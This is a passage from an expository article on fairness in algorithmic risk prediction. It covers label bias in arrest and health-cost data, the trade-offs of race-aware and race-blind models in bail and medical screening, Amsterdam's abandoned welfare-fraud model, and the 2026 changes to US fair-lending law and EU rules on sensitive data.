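Here Y is the true outcome, X is the other features, and Ŷ is the prediction of the recorded outcome from X and the feature in question. E means the average over everyone. The first term measures how much the feature changes predictions among people with the same X, and it can't be negative. The second measures whether those changes follow the true outcome. If they tend to run opposite to it, the covariance is negative and both terms add error, so using the feature makes the predictions less accurate.

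The rule assumes that the feature enters the prediction linearly. In that case, the theorem also implies that dropping the feature helps whenever its covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the recorded one, even if the two don't have opposite signs. In an illustrative simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, leaving out neighbourhood improves predictions of behaviour until its direct effect on behaviour is nearly as large as its direct effect on arrests (about 0.38, compared with 0.40).

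None of this applies if the record is merely noisy. In the paper's supplement, Zanger-Tishler and his co-authors prove that extra features can't make the best possible predictions worse when the recorded outcome is the true outcome plus random error unrelated to the features.

To try the rule on real cases, the researchers used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and a second also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows which of these people committed new crimes, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted offending better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, and the larger model did better when they assumed those people offended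 sufficiently more.

The test shows how much depends on the assumption, but not which assumption is right. Still, the rule weakens Mayson's claim that limiting features is futile. A feature that helps to predict arrest may make predictions of crime worse, and dropping it would then reduce accuracy only as measured against arrests. The arrest counts would still overstate what people in heavily policed areas have done. The causal correction described earlier subtracts the extra arrests, but the modeller has to know how many there are, whereas the rule requires only the direction of each relationship.

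### Predicting cost instead of illness

In health care, researchers could compare the recorded outcome with something closer to the true one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial model that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The model was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care. Black patients have less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spend less on them than on equally sick white patients.

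The researchers examined 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the threshold. That share rose to 46.5 percent when the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally sick.

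Better features wouldn't have solved this, because a model that predicted cost perfectly would still give a Black patient the same score as a healthier white patient whose care cost as much. The manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with the number of chronic conditions. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the new target reduced one measure of the bias by 86 percent. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84 percent.

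Changing the features can help a little even when the model still predicts the wrong target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the same data to train two models to predict cost. One used all 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out demographic facts and past spending. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. This improvement from removing features would be puzzling if cost were the right thing to predict.

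### Experiments with false records

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the effects of deliberately damaging the training data while leaving the test data unchanged. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, or changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. In the COMPAS data, the second change meant recording Black people as reoffending when they hadn't, much like the ten false entries above.

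The table gives results for four of the eight comparisons. The gap is the difference between groups in how often the model correctly predicts the favourable outcome or, for the chest images, correctly detects disease. The second column shows how well the features predict group membership, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Data | Group predicted from features | Gap, original data | Group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
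|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census records (gender) | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest images (gender) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment (race) | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

False labels usually did far more damage than leaving people out of the training data. In six of the eight comparisons, excluding the disadvantaged group altogether gave a smaller gap than training with a fifth of the labels changed, although some of the differences were tiny. Collecting more data on a group may therefore do little good if the records about it are wrong.

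The strength of the proxies determined whom the false labels harmed. If the features revealed a person's group, the model learned to treat that group worse. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from the census data, false labels widened the gap less. In the COMPAS data, the proxies were too weak for the model to tell the groups apart well, so the false labels made its predictions worse for white people too. A stable gap therefore doesn't show that the labels are accurate. The experiments also treat the original records as true, so they can't show how much label bias COMPAS already had.

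### Correcting a record without knowing the truth

If arrests are biased, a modeller could adjust the arrest data before training. Mayson objects that this requires knowing the size of the bias, and hardly anyone does. Courts use arrests because they can't observe crime directly. An adjustment based on a guess would replace one distortion with another. The scores would no longer reflect the recorded data, and no one could show that they reflected actual crime.

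Mayson proposes predicting something closer to the harm that matters, such as violent crime, or not predicting at all. She notes that even data on violent arrests could be skewed if white communities were less likely to report domestic violence. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission decided that it couldn't predict violence accurately enough to give judges a score for it, and she commends the commission for admitting this.

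Fogliato and colleagues partly support her, warning that a modeller who tries to remove bias using only rearrest data could worsen the bias in predicting actual offending. Police incident reports alone can't supply the correction, because they leave out unreported crimes and don't follow offenders over time. Studies that ask people about their own offending avoid both problems, but most cover young people in a few places.

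But using the record as it stands also means guessing that its bias is zero. Johndrow and Lum made the opposite guess when they assumed that reoffending doesn't differ by race. Giving up prediction doesn't avoid the choice either, since a judge deciding whom to release will still rely on the same arrests.

A modeller may not need to know the exact size of the bias, as long as the decision is the same across the plausible range. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend testing a choice of features under many assumptions about the true outcome, or measuring that outcome for a small sample. In the invented court, if at least five of the recorded absences are false, colorblinding predicts who really misses court better than omitting race does. An auditor could check the files against hearing transcripts to find out whether the number is closer to zero or to ten. No such check exists for unreported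 crimes, so Mayson's objection is much stronger for tools that predict offending than for those that predict missed hearings or illness.

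## What the repairs cost on real data

The simplest measure of a repair's downside is how much accuracy the model loses. But a modeller also needs to know whose predictions get worse, and whether the improvement lasts once an agency uses the model on new people. In Yang and Dobbie's New York simulations, the loss of accuracy was usually tiny, and theory allows for small losses when base rates are close. Studies of other data have found larger losses, and researchers disagree about whether those losses are real.

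### The same ranking accuracy, different decisions

Studies of repairs often report AUC, which depends only on the order of people's scores. If a court adds ten points to every white defendant's score, only pairs of one Black and one white defendant can switch places, and only if their scores were less than ten points apart. Some switches correct a mistake and others create one, so the overall AUC may barely change. But courts make decisions at a cut-off, and everyone whose score crosses it gets a different decision.

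Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020), in *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, compared three ways of handling race in the federal supervision tool they had studied earlier. They tried to predict arrests for violence in a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people. One version omitted race, one blinded the scores to race's effects, and one included race. All three ranked people about equally well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72, but the correlation between score and race ranged from zero to 0.21.

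If the groups are equal in size and their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a correlation of 0.21 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other about 62 percent of the time. With no correlation, it would be 50 percent. The versions would look interchangeable if compared only by AUC.

Skeem and Lowenkamp found that giving the model access to race could produce the best calibration and the least imbalance in error rates. This is consistent with the theorems about differing base rates, which rule out perfect balance but leave room for improvement. The versions of the model still made different trade-offs between equal false-positive rates and a high-risk label that means the same thing across racial groups.

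Besides adding or subtracting points by race, a race-aware model can give the same feature a different weight for each race. *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* calls these separate weightings "tracks" and gives an example in which two defendants each have two drug convictions and six points from other features. If police target Black people for drug arrests, a conviction might count for two points on the white track and one on the Black track. The white defendant then scores ten, which counts as high risk, and the Black defendant scores eight. According to the paper, it is unclear whether Skeem and Lowenkamp tailored a formula to white people in this way or used a general one as their baseline.

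### The price of equal detention in Broward County

A court can also leave the scores unchanged and use a different cut-off for each race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how much this would reduce public safety. They took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data and trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model left out race, and adding it didn't improve the AUC of 0.75.

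They assumed the court would detain 30 percent of defendants, the share COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. With a single cut-off, the court would detain 39 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those with no later arrest for violence, it would detain 31 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. The table shows the downsides of removing these differences while still detaining 30 percent overall. "Low risk" defendants are those the court would have released under the single cut-off.

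| Requirement | Low-risk share of people detained | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

For every 1,000 defendants, equalizing detention rates would mean detaining about 51 white defendants whom the single cut-off would release, and releasing about 51 Black defendants whom it would detain. About a tenth of all decisions would change, although every defendant's score would stay the same.

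These are the lowest prices available with those scores, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that cut-offs set separately for each race are the cheapest way to meet each of the first two requirements. (The third needs a separate cut-off for each combination of race and conviction history.) They measure the value of a detention policy as:

Value = sum over detained people of (pᵢ − c)

Here pᵢ is a person's risk of committing a violent crime if released, and c is the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. If c is 0.2, detention is worthwhile only for people whose risk is above 20 percent. Without a fairness requirement, the best policy is therefore a single cut-off of 20 percent for everybody.

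Now suppose the court must detain equal shares of each race. If it detains a Black defendant with a 20 percent risk and releases one with a 40 percent risk, swapping them would prevent an extra 0.2 violent crimes on average without changing the share of Black defendants detained. The court can keep making such swaps until it is detaining the riskiest people in each group, which means using a separate risk cut-off for each race.

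A court can keep false-positive rates equal across races and still prevent more violent crime by detaining higher-risk people in place of lower-risk people of the same race. If it releases ten people with a 20 percent risk, it frees about eight who wouldn't have committed a violent crime. It could then detain 13 people of the same race with a 40 percent risk, about eight of whom would also be false positives. This would prevent about five violent crimes instead of two.

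The proof also shows why repairing features usually loses more accuracy than using separate cut-offs to reach parity. Changing features one at a time can rank a safer Black defendant as higher risk than a riskier one, which reduces accuracy without making the races any more equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that, as with squared error, quantile repair gives the best result only when applied to the final scores. But separate cut-offs require the court to use race openly in each decision.

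The estimates count only immediate effects, so they leave out what detention does to someone's job or later behaviour. They also weight all violent crimes equally. The 9 percent is a share of the violence by released defendants, not of all violence in the county.

A single cut-off isn't automatically fair either, even with calibrated scores. In an example from the same paper, 20 percent of each race reoffend and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. The model uses past arrests to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but doesn't use the available information about white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated, yet the court detains only Black defendants. The case for a single cut-off therefore depends on the model using the available information equally well for everyone.

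### Whether the lost accuracy matters

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that such estimates measure the wrong thing. Because arrest records have label bias, a model that predicts arrests less accurately may predict crime more accurately. On this view, a fairness requirement doesn't reduce safety as long as it doesn't correct for more bias than the arrest data contain.

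They tested two models on a follow-up dataset that records rearrests. One was the usual model, tuned for accuracy, and the other had to rate nearly equal shares of Black people and everyone else as high-risk. The counts below come from their published results and cover 621 Black people and 623 others.

| | Usual model | Equal-rates model |
|---|---|---|
| Black people rated high risk | 218 | 14 |
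| Other people rated high risk | 82 | 9 |
| Rated high risk, no rearrest | 90 | 3 |
| Rated low risk, then rearrested | 231 | 421 |
| Correct ratings | 74% | 66% |

The second model achieves equality by rating almost nobody high risk. A court that followed it would release nearly everyone. Some critics of detention would welcome that, but a court could do it without a model. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of people detained fixed and asked how much more violence would follow. The two papers disagree about the tradeoffs of fairness partly because they evaluate different policies.

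The equal-rates model misses 190 more rearrests and makes 87 fewer false alarms, so it is less accurate when judged by the arrest records. If those 87 people really committed no crime, it becomes the more accurate model once at least 52 of the 190 rearrests don't reflect the kind of crime the court cares about. That is quite possible if the court cares only about violence, since the records include arrests for many other offences. But when the crime is rare, rating everyone low risk can be more accurate still, so the number of correct ratings is a poor guide to which model is useful.

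A second test by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai supports their argument better. When they required more equal error rates instead, the number of people rated high risk fell by about half, from 431 to 219. Even measured against the arrest records, the share of correct ratings, calculated from their counts, fell only from 76.5 to 75.9 percent. False alarms fell from 141 to 39, but missed rearrests rose from 151 to 261, so a court that fears missed rearrests more than false alarms would still object.

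Their most dramatic figure is harder to interpret. They report that the equal-rates model was 31 percent less accurate for Black people, but the dataset doesn't record who reoffended, so accuracy here appears to mean agreement with COMPAS's own ratings, which can be wrong. Their summary of an earlier mortgage study has a similar problem. A repair in that study raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494 and increased false positives by 362 percent. The data recorded lenders' decisions, not repayment, so a false positive was someone a lender had turned down, who might have repaid the loan.

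The dispute also depends on how biased the arrest data are, which neither paper measures. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that COMPAS gives Black people scores 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people, and think biased arrests are a likely reason. They say the comparison controls for criminal history, but the variables listed in their appendix include no past arrests or convictions, so differences in criminal history could explain some of the gap.

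They also cite a meta-analysis that found police more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues predicted arrests for violence, and Fogliato and colleagues found that police were more likely to arrest white suspects for robbery and assault. The objection is therefore much stronger against tools that predict arrest for any offence. For violent arrests, the 9 percent could be too high or too low.

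### When leaving race out harms patients

In medicine, many people who want race in a model are trying to protect minority patients. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in southern California who had undergone surgery for colorectal cancer. Doctors can use the predicted risk of recurrence to decide who needs intensive follow-up. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5 percent of white patients and in between 12.5 and 13.8 percent of patients in the other groups.

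The researchers built four models. The first left out race. The second included it and let its effect vary with cancer stage. The third let race change the effect of every feature, and the fourth consisted of a separate model for each group. The table compares the first two, assuming that patients with a predicted risk above 5 percent get intensive follow-up.

| Patients | Recurrences missed, race omitted | Recurrences missed, race included | Unneeded follow-up, race omitted | Unneeded follow-up, race included |
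|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| All | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

Both models had an AUC of 0.75 and missed about 34 recurrences in total. But the model that included race missed roughly ten more among white patients and about ten fewer among everyone else. The overall figures don't show the harm of leaving race out because fewer misses among white patients offset the additional misses among everyone else.

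Including race also improved predictions for Black patients across the range of risk. Without it, the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Khor and colleagues calculated net benefit, which weighs missed recurrences against unneeded follow-up, as a percentage of the maximum any model could achieve. Including race raised net benefit from 65.7% to 67.5% for Asian and Pacific Islander patients but lowered it from 72.5% to 70.9% for Black patients. For Hispanic patients, giving everyone intensive follow-up had a higher net benefit than using any of the models.

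The two more elaborate models did worse overall, with AUCs of 0.73. Khor and colleagues think the groups were too small, since a separate model for Asian and Pacific Islander patients was trained on only 490 people. A race-aware model needs enough data on each group to estimate how that group's risks differ.

The harm from leaving race out is clearer for diabetes. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used national health survey data on 18,000 adults and assumed that screening is worthwhile for anyone with a diabetes risk above 1.5 percent. A model based on age and body-mass index alone underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Screening based on this model would miss nearly 14 percent of Asian patients who could expect to benefit and needlessly include about 9 percent of white patients.

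For example, the race-blind model gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body-mass index of 21.5 a diabetes risk of about 1.15 percent, so the patient isn't screened. The true rate among Asian patients with that score is close to 2 percent. A 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5 gets a score of 1.9 percent and is screened, although only 1.3 percent of similar white patients have diabetes.

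Calculators already in use have related problems. Kennedy's *Omitting Race, Ethnicity from Risk Models May Lead to Health Disparities* describes research that found three established diabetes models miscalibrated for Black and white people. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports that a model without race overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others. The model with race identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and white women who would.

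Race may also help when a feature is less reliable for one group. The screening model in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* lets a family history of colorectal cancer count differently for Black patients. But Khor and colleagues mention cases in which researchers replaced race with other clinical measurements without making predictions worse for any group.

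### Whether a high score brings help or punishment

A model that leaves out race underestimates the risk of Asian patients in the diabetes data and of Black defendants in the New York bail data. This error causes the patients to miss a useful test but lets more of the defendants go free. To tell whether a race-blind model hurts a group, a modeller has to know whether it overestimates or underestimates the group's risk and what happens to people with high scores.

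| Without race, the group's scores are | A high score brings punishment | A high score brings help |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | More people go free (Black defendants in New York) | People miss out on help (Asian patients and diabetes screening) |
| Too high | People lose freedom unnecessarily (Black men and PATTERN's general score) | People get help they don't need (white patients and diabetes screening) |

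Someone can consistently want race in a diabetes calculator and out of a bail tool if they care more about the consequences for a disadvantaged group than about a general rule on race. Those consequences aren't always simple, though. Unneeded screening can cost a patient a day's pay, and when a released defendant commits a violent crime, the victim is often of the same race.

Forcing equal rates can also harm people when the decision is whether to help them. At the 1.5 percent cut-off, 93 percent of Asian patients and 76 percent of white patients qualify for diabetes screening. To screen 85 percent of each group, doctors would have to use cut-offs of about 2.5 percent for Asian patients and 1 percent for white patients. Some Asian patients would then lose tests they need, and some white patients would get tests that do them more harm than good. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find the same problem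 with equal false-negative rates.

The choice is harder when there isn't enough help for everyone. The same researchers imagine a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Maximizing appearances produces 730 extra ones, with about 30 percent of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produces 710, or 20 fewer. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say there is no single correct choice.

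### A repair that didn't last in Amsterdam

All these results come from past data or simulations, but Amsterdam tried a repaired model, Smart Check, on new cases. The model used 15 pieces of information to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city trained it on historical data and planned a pilot from April to July 2023, in which an employee would check the model's labels. A high score therefore led to closer scrutiny, not an automatic refusal.

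The city had found bias in early tests and revised the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says officials were confident before the pilot that they had built a fair system. But some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city abandoned the model, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a newsletter article from The Digital Speaker, reports that the model at first wrongly singled out migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women.

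The newsletter reports that the city had tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose investigators had marked 60 of 100 applications from migrants as suspicious and 40 of 100 from Dutch nationals. If each marked migrant application counts as 0.83 of a case and each unmarked one as 1.25, the migrants' totals become 50 marked and 50 unmarked. Reversing the weights gives Dutch nationals the same totals.

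Those weights fit the old applications. If the groups differ less among new applicants, the same weights can overcorrect and reverse the bias. Balancing the data by nationality also doesn't guarantee balance between men and women. Either problem, or chance in a short pilot, could produce a reversal like Amsterdam's, and the published summaries don't establish which did.

Few agencies check their models this carefully. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency told the journalists it had never audited its model for bias.

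## What the law lets a modeller do with race

What a modeller may do with race depends partly on who will use the model. In the United States, the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause applies to courts, police and other public bodies, while statutes cover private lenders, landlords and employers.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, either openly or through a stand-in chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without a good enough reason. A disparate-impact claim doesn't require proof that the person using the rule meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court first allowed such claims in a 1971 employment case, according to the Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026).

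Suppose a lender can choose between two equally accurate rules, one of which produces a smaller gap between Black and white rejection rates. Where disparate impact law applies, a rejected applicant could argue that the lender should have used the rule with the smaller gap. If only disparate treatment is illegal, the lender can keep the rule with the larger gap unless it chose that rule because of race.

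The Equal Protection Clause bans only intentional discrimination, so unequal results alone don't violate it. A defendant who challenges a race-blind bail tool under the clause therefore has to show that officials meant to discriminate.

### When each repair needs race

| When the repair needs race | Repairs | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Omitting race, dropping features by judgement | Disparate impact, where it applies |
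| Only while building the model | Dropping features after an audit, searching for alternatives, colorblinding, minorities-as-whites, discrimination-free averaging, most methods of erasing race from embeddings | A court might treat the choice of model as a racial decision |
| When scoring or deciding | Race-aware models, residualising, quantile repair, separate cut-offs | Disparate treatment |

Repairs that use race during scoring are the hardest to defend. Residualising, for example, gives two defendants with the same record different scores if their races differ. A public body that classifies people by race must show that it has a compelling interest and uses race no more than necessary. Federal rules for lenders are stricter and bar statistical credit-scoring systems from using race as a variable at all, though they allow age within limits.

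### Using race only to set the weights

Yang and Dobbie challenge the common legal view that using race in a government model always violates the Constitution. They argue that two methods, colorblinding and minorities-as-whites, uphold equal protection because neither treats anyone differently for belonging to a racial group. The modeller uses race only to set the weights, so people with the same record get the same score. They argue that ordinary race-blind tools do worse by this standard because their features act as proxies for race.

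Some scholars defend race-conscious repairs as affirmative action, which has to meet a demanding legal standard. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article written before the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on university admissions, argues that many repairs don't need this defence because they don't discriminate against anyone. If an employer drops an arbitrary requirement because it shuts out Black applicants, the requirement disappears for everybody, and removing an unfair feature from a model is similar.

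The article also questions what white applicants lose when a modeller makes such a change. Equally accurate models often disagree about individuals, so an applicant whom one of them would approve has no special claim to be judged by that model. According to the article, the comparison with affirmative action is even weaker in criminal justice, because courts impose punishments rather than distribute jobs or university places.

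According to the article, safe strategies include fixing problems in the training data and reconsidering what the model should predict. Health-care researchers' decision to stop predicting cost alone would probably qualify. The article treats the use of race during scoring as a separate problem. It describes some repairs as probably unlawful, but places some uses of race at that stage in a grey area where they might be defensible.

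### The stricter reading after 2023

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court ruled against using race in university admissions. The case did not concern risk models, but officials have since used it to support a stricter view of equal protection, under which choosing a neutral policy because of its racial results is itself a racial decision. Justice Scalia had made the argument in 2009, writing that disparate-impact rules in employment law put "a racial thumb on the scales".

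In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, relied on both the admissions decision and Scalia's argument. It worried that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims would balance their decisions by race. The CFPB called this a constitutional concern and did not claim that the Supreme Court had settled the issue. Critics replied that the admissions case didn't involve disparate impact, and that approving one borrower doesn't require rejecting another.

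This view threatens the search for a less discriminatory alternative more than it threatens colorblinding, because only the search involves choosing a model by its racial results. Colorblinding could even widen the score gap if Black defendants were less risky than white defendants with the same features, as in Mayson's New Orleans example.

A modeller could therefore argue that colorblinding isn't racial balancing. A judge who objects to any use of racial data in setting the weights would still reject that argument. The Supreme Court had no reason to consider whether racial data may be used this way, because its case was about admissions.

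### The 2026 changes to lending rules

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. For decades the regulation included an "effects test", under which a neutral practice with unequal effects could be illegal. A lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless another practice with less unequal effects could reasonably have met the same need. Lenders therefore had a strong legal reason to search for less discriminatory alternatives.

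The CFPB removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July, the date listed in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office, the GAO. Most of the roughly 64,500 commenters had opposed the proposal.

The CFPB based its decision on the wording of the lending act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and doesn't mention effects. The housing and employment statutes do refer to the effects of an action, such as making a home unavailable to someone, and the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under both.

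Critics cited a 1976 Senate report that said courts could consider the effects of lenders' practices. The CFPB gave more weight to the act's text. Two federal appeals courts had found that the act covers disparate impact, and two others had assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, so a court could still reject the CFPB's reading.

The Justice Department took the same position on 12 June, concluding that the act covers only intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the act, followed on 7 August with its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. The FTC will no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context, but it will still bring disparate-treatment cases against lenders. The policy doesn't override state law, and later commissioners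 could abandon it because it doesn't bind the FTC.

On 29 October, the National Urban League, a civil rights group, and an association of community development corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts to challenge the CFPB's rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. They object that the rule removes the effects test, puts new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying.

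Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this lawsuit as the second over the changes. The suit was about five weeks old in early December. When the CFPB issued the rule, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted litigation could take years.

States can still enforce their own stricter laws, and American Banker lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among those that have them. California's legislature has also passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026). The bill was still awaiting the governor's decision when Place reported this on 3 September.

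Mortgage lenders can also still be sued for disparate impact under the federal Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore predicts that the change will matter most for credit cards, personal loans and some car and business loans.

### Less reason to search for alternatives

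For those loans, lenders have lost much of their legal reason to look for a model with a smaller gap. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The loss of legal pressure matters most when an alternative is fairer but less profitable, like the ones Upstart's monitors found, because a company then has little reason to adopt it. Lenders still have a commercial reason to adopt an alternative that predicts better, and a national lender may keep searching for alternatives because it would rather use one model everywhere than build separate ones for stricter states.

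The records of a search could also become evidence against the lender if a regulator treats choosing a model by its racial results as discrimination. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

The FTC has gone further and called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the usual way of estimating race from surnames and addresses, "dodgy" and "sordid". It cites high error rates for racial minorities. Those errors are a real problem, but a lender can't measure the gap without race data or estimates.

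### More attention to proxies

Regulation B still prohibits neutral features that act as proxies if a lender designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by race. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026), this prohibition is the only remaining way to challenge a neutral feature under the regulation. Critics who would once have relied on unequal results may therefore look harder for evidence that a lender chose a feature because of race.

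The strongest statistical evidence would be a feature that is closely tied to race but adds almost nothing to predictions, since the lender would struggle to give an innocent reason for using it. Few features in real models add so little. A history of missed payments would be much harder to challenge, even if it differed greatly by race, because it helps to predict default.

Tests for proxies also can't show why a lender chose a feature. In a 1979 case about a public employer, the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will hurt a group isn't the same as adopting it for that reason. Even so, a lender that finds a strong proxy with little predictive value and keeps it would struggle to explain why. Some lenders may choose not to test for proxies so that they never have to explain such a decision.

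The ban also covers features meant to help a group. Upstart adjusted income figures for colleges according to their racial makeup. A regulator could now argue that a lender who did this was designing a proxy to favour some applicants by race.

Banning close proxies regardless of the lender's intention would raise a different problem, because nearly every useful feature is correlated with race. Yang and Dobbie describe a 2019 federal housing proposal that would have let landlords screen tenants with a model only if none of its inputs were "substitutes or close proxies" for race or other protected characteristics. Landlords would have needed to know how strong a correlation makes a proxy "close".

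### Sensitive data in the European Union

European Union data protection law forbids processing information about racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include models that assess creditworthiness and some that estimate the risk of reoffending.

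To use data on race to correct bias, a developer has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. The developer must limit reuse of the data, control who sees it and keep it from other organisations. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying those rules and extending the exception to other AI systems. Developers who want to rely on the exception should check which wording and dates are in force.

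The exception suits repairs that need race only while the modeller builds or tests the model. It is a poor basis for residualising, which would require a bank to keep using racial data on new applicants. It also doesn't oblige anyone to disclose their ethnic origin, so a developer may be unable to get the data it is allowed to use.

European law still has a rule similar to disparate impact. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits neutral practices that put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. This gives European lenders a legal reason to look for models with less unequal results, in addition to their limited right to use the data needed to find them.
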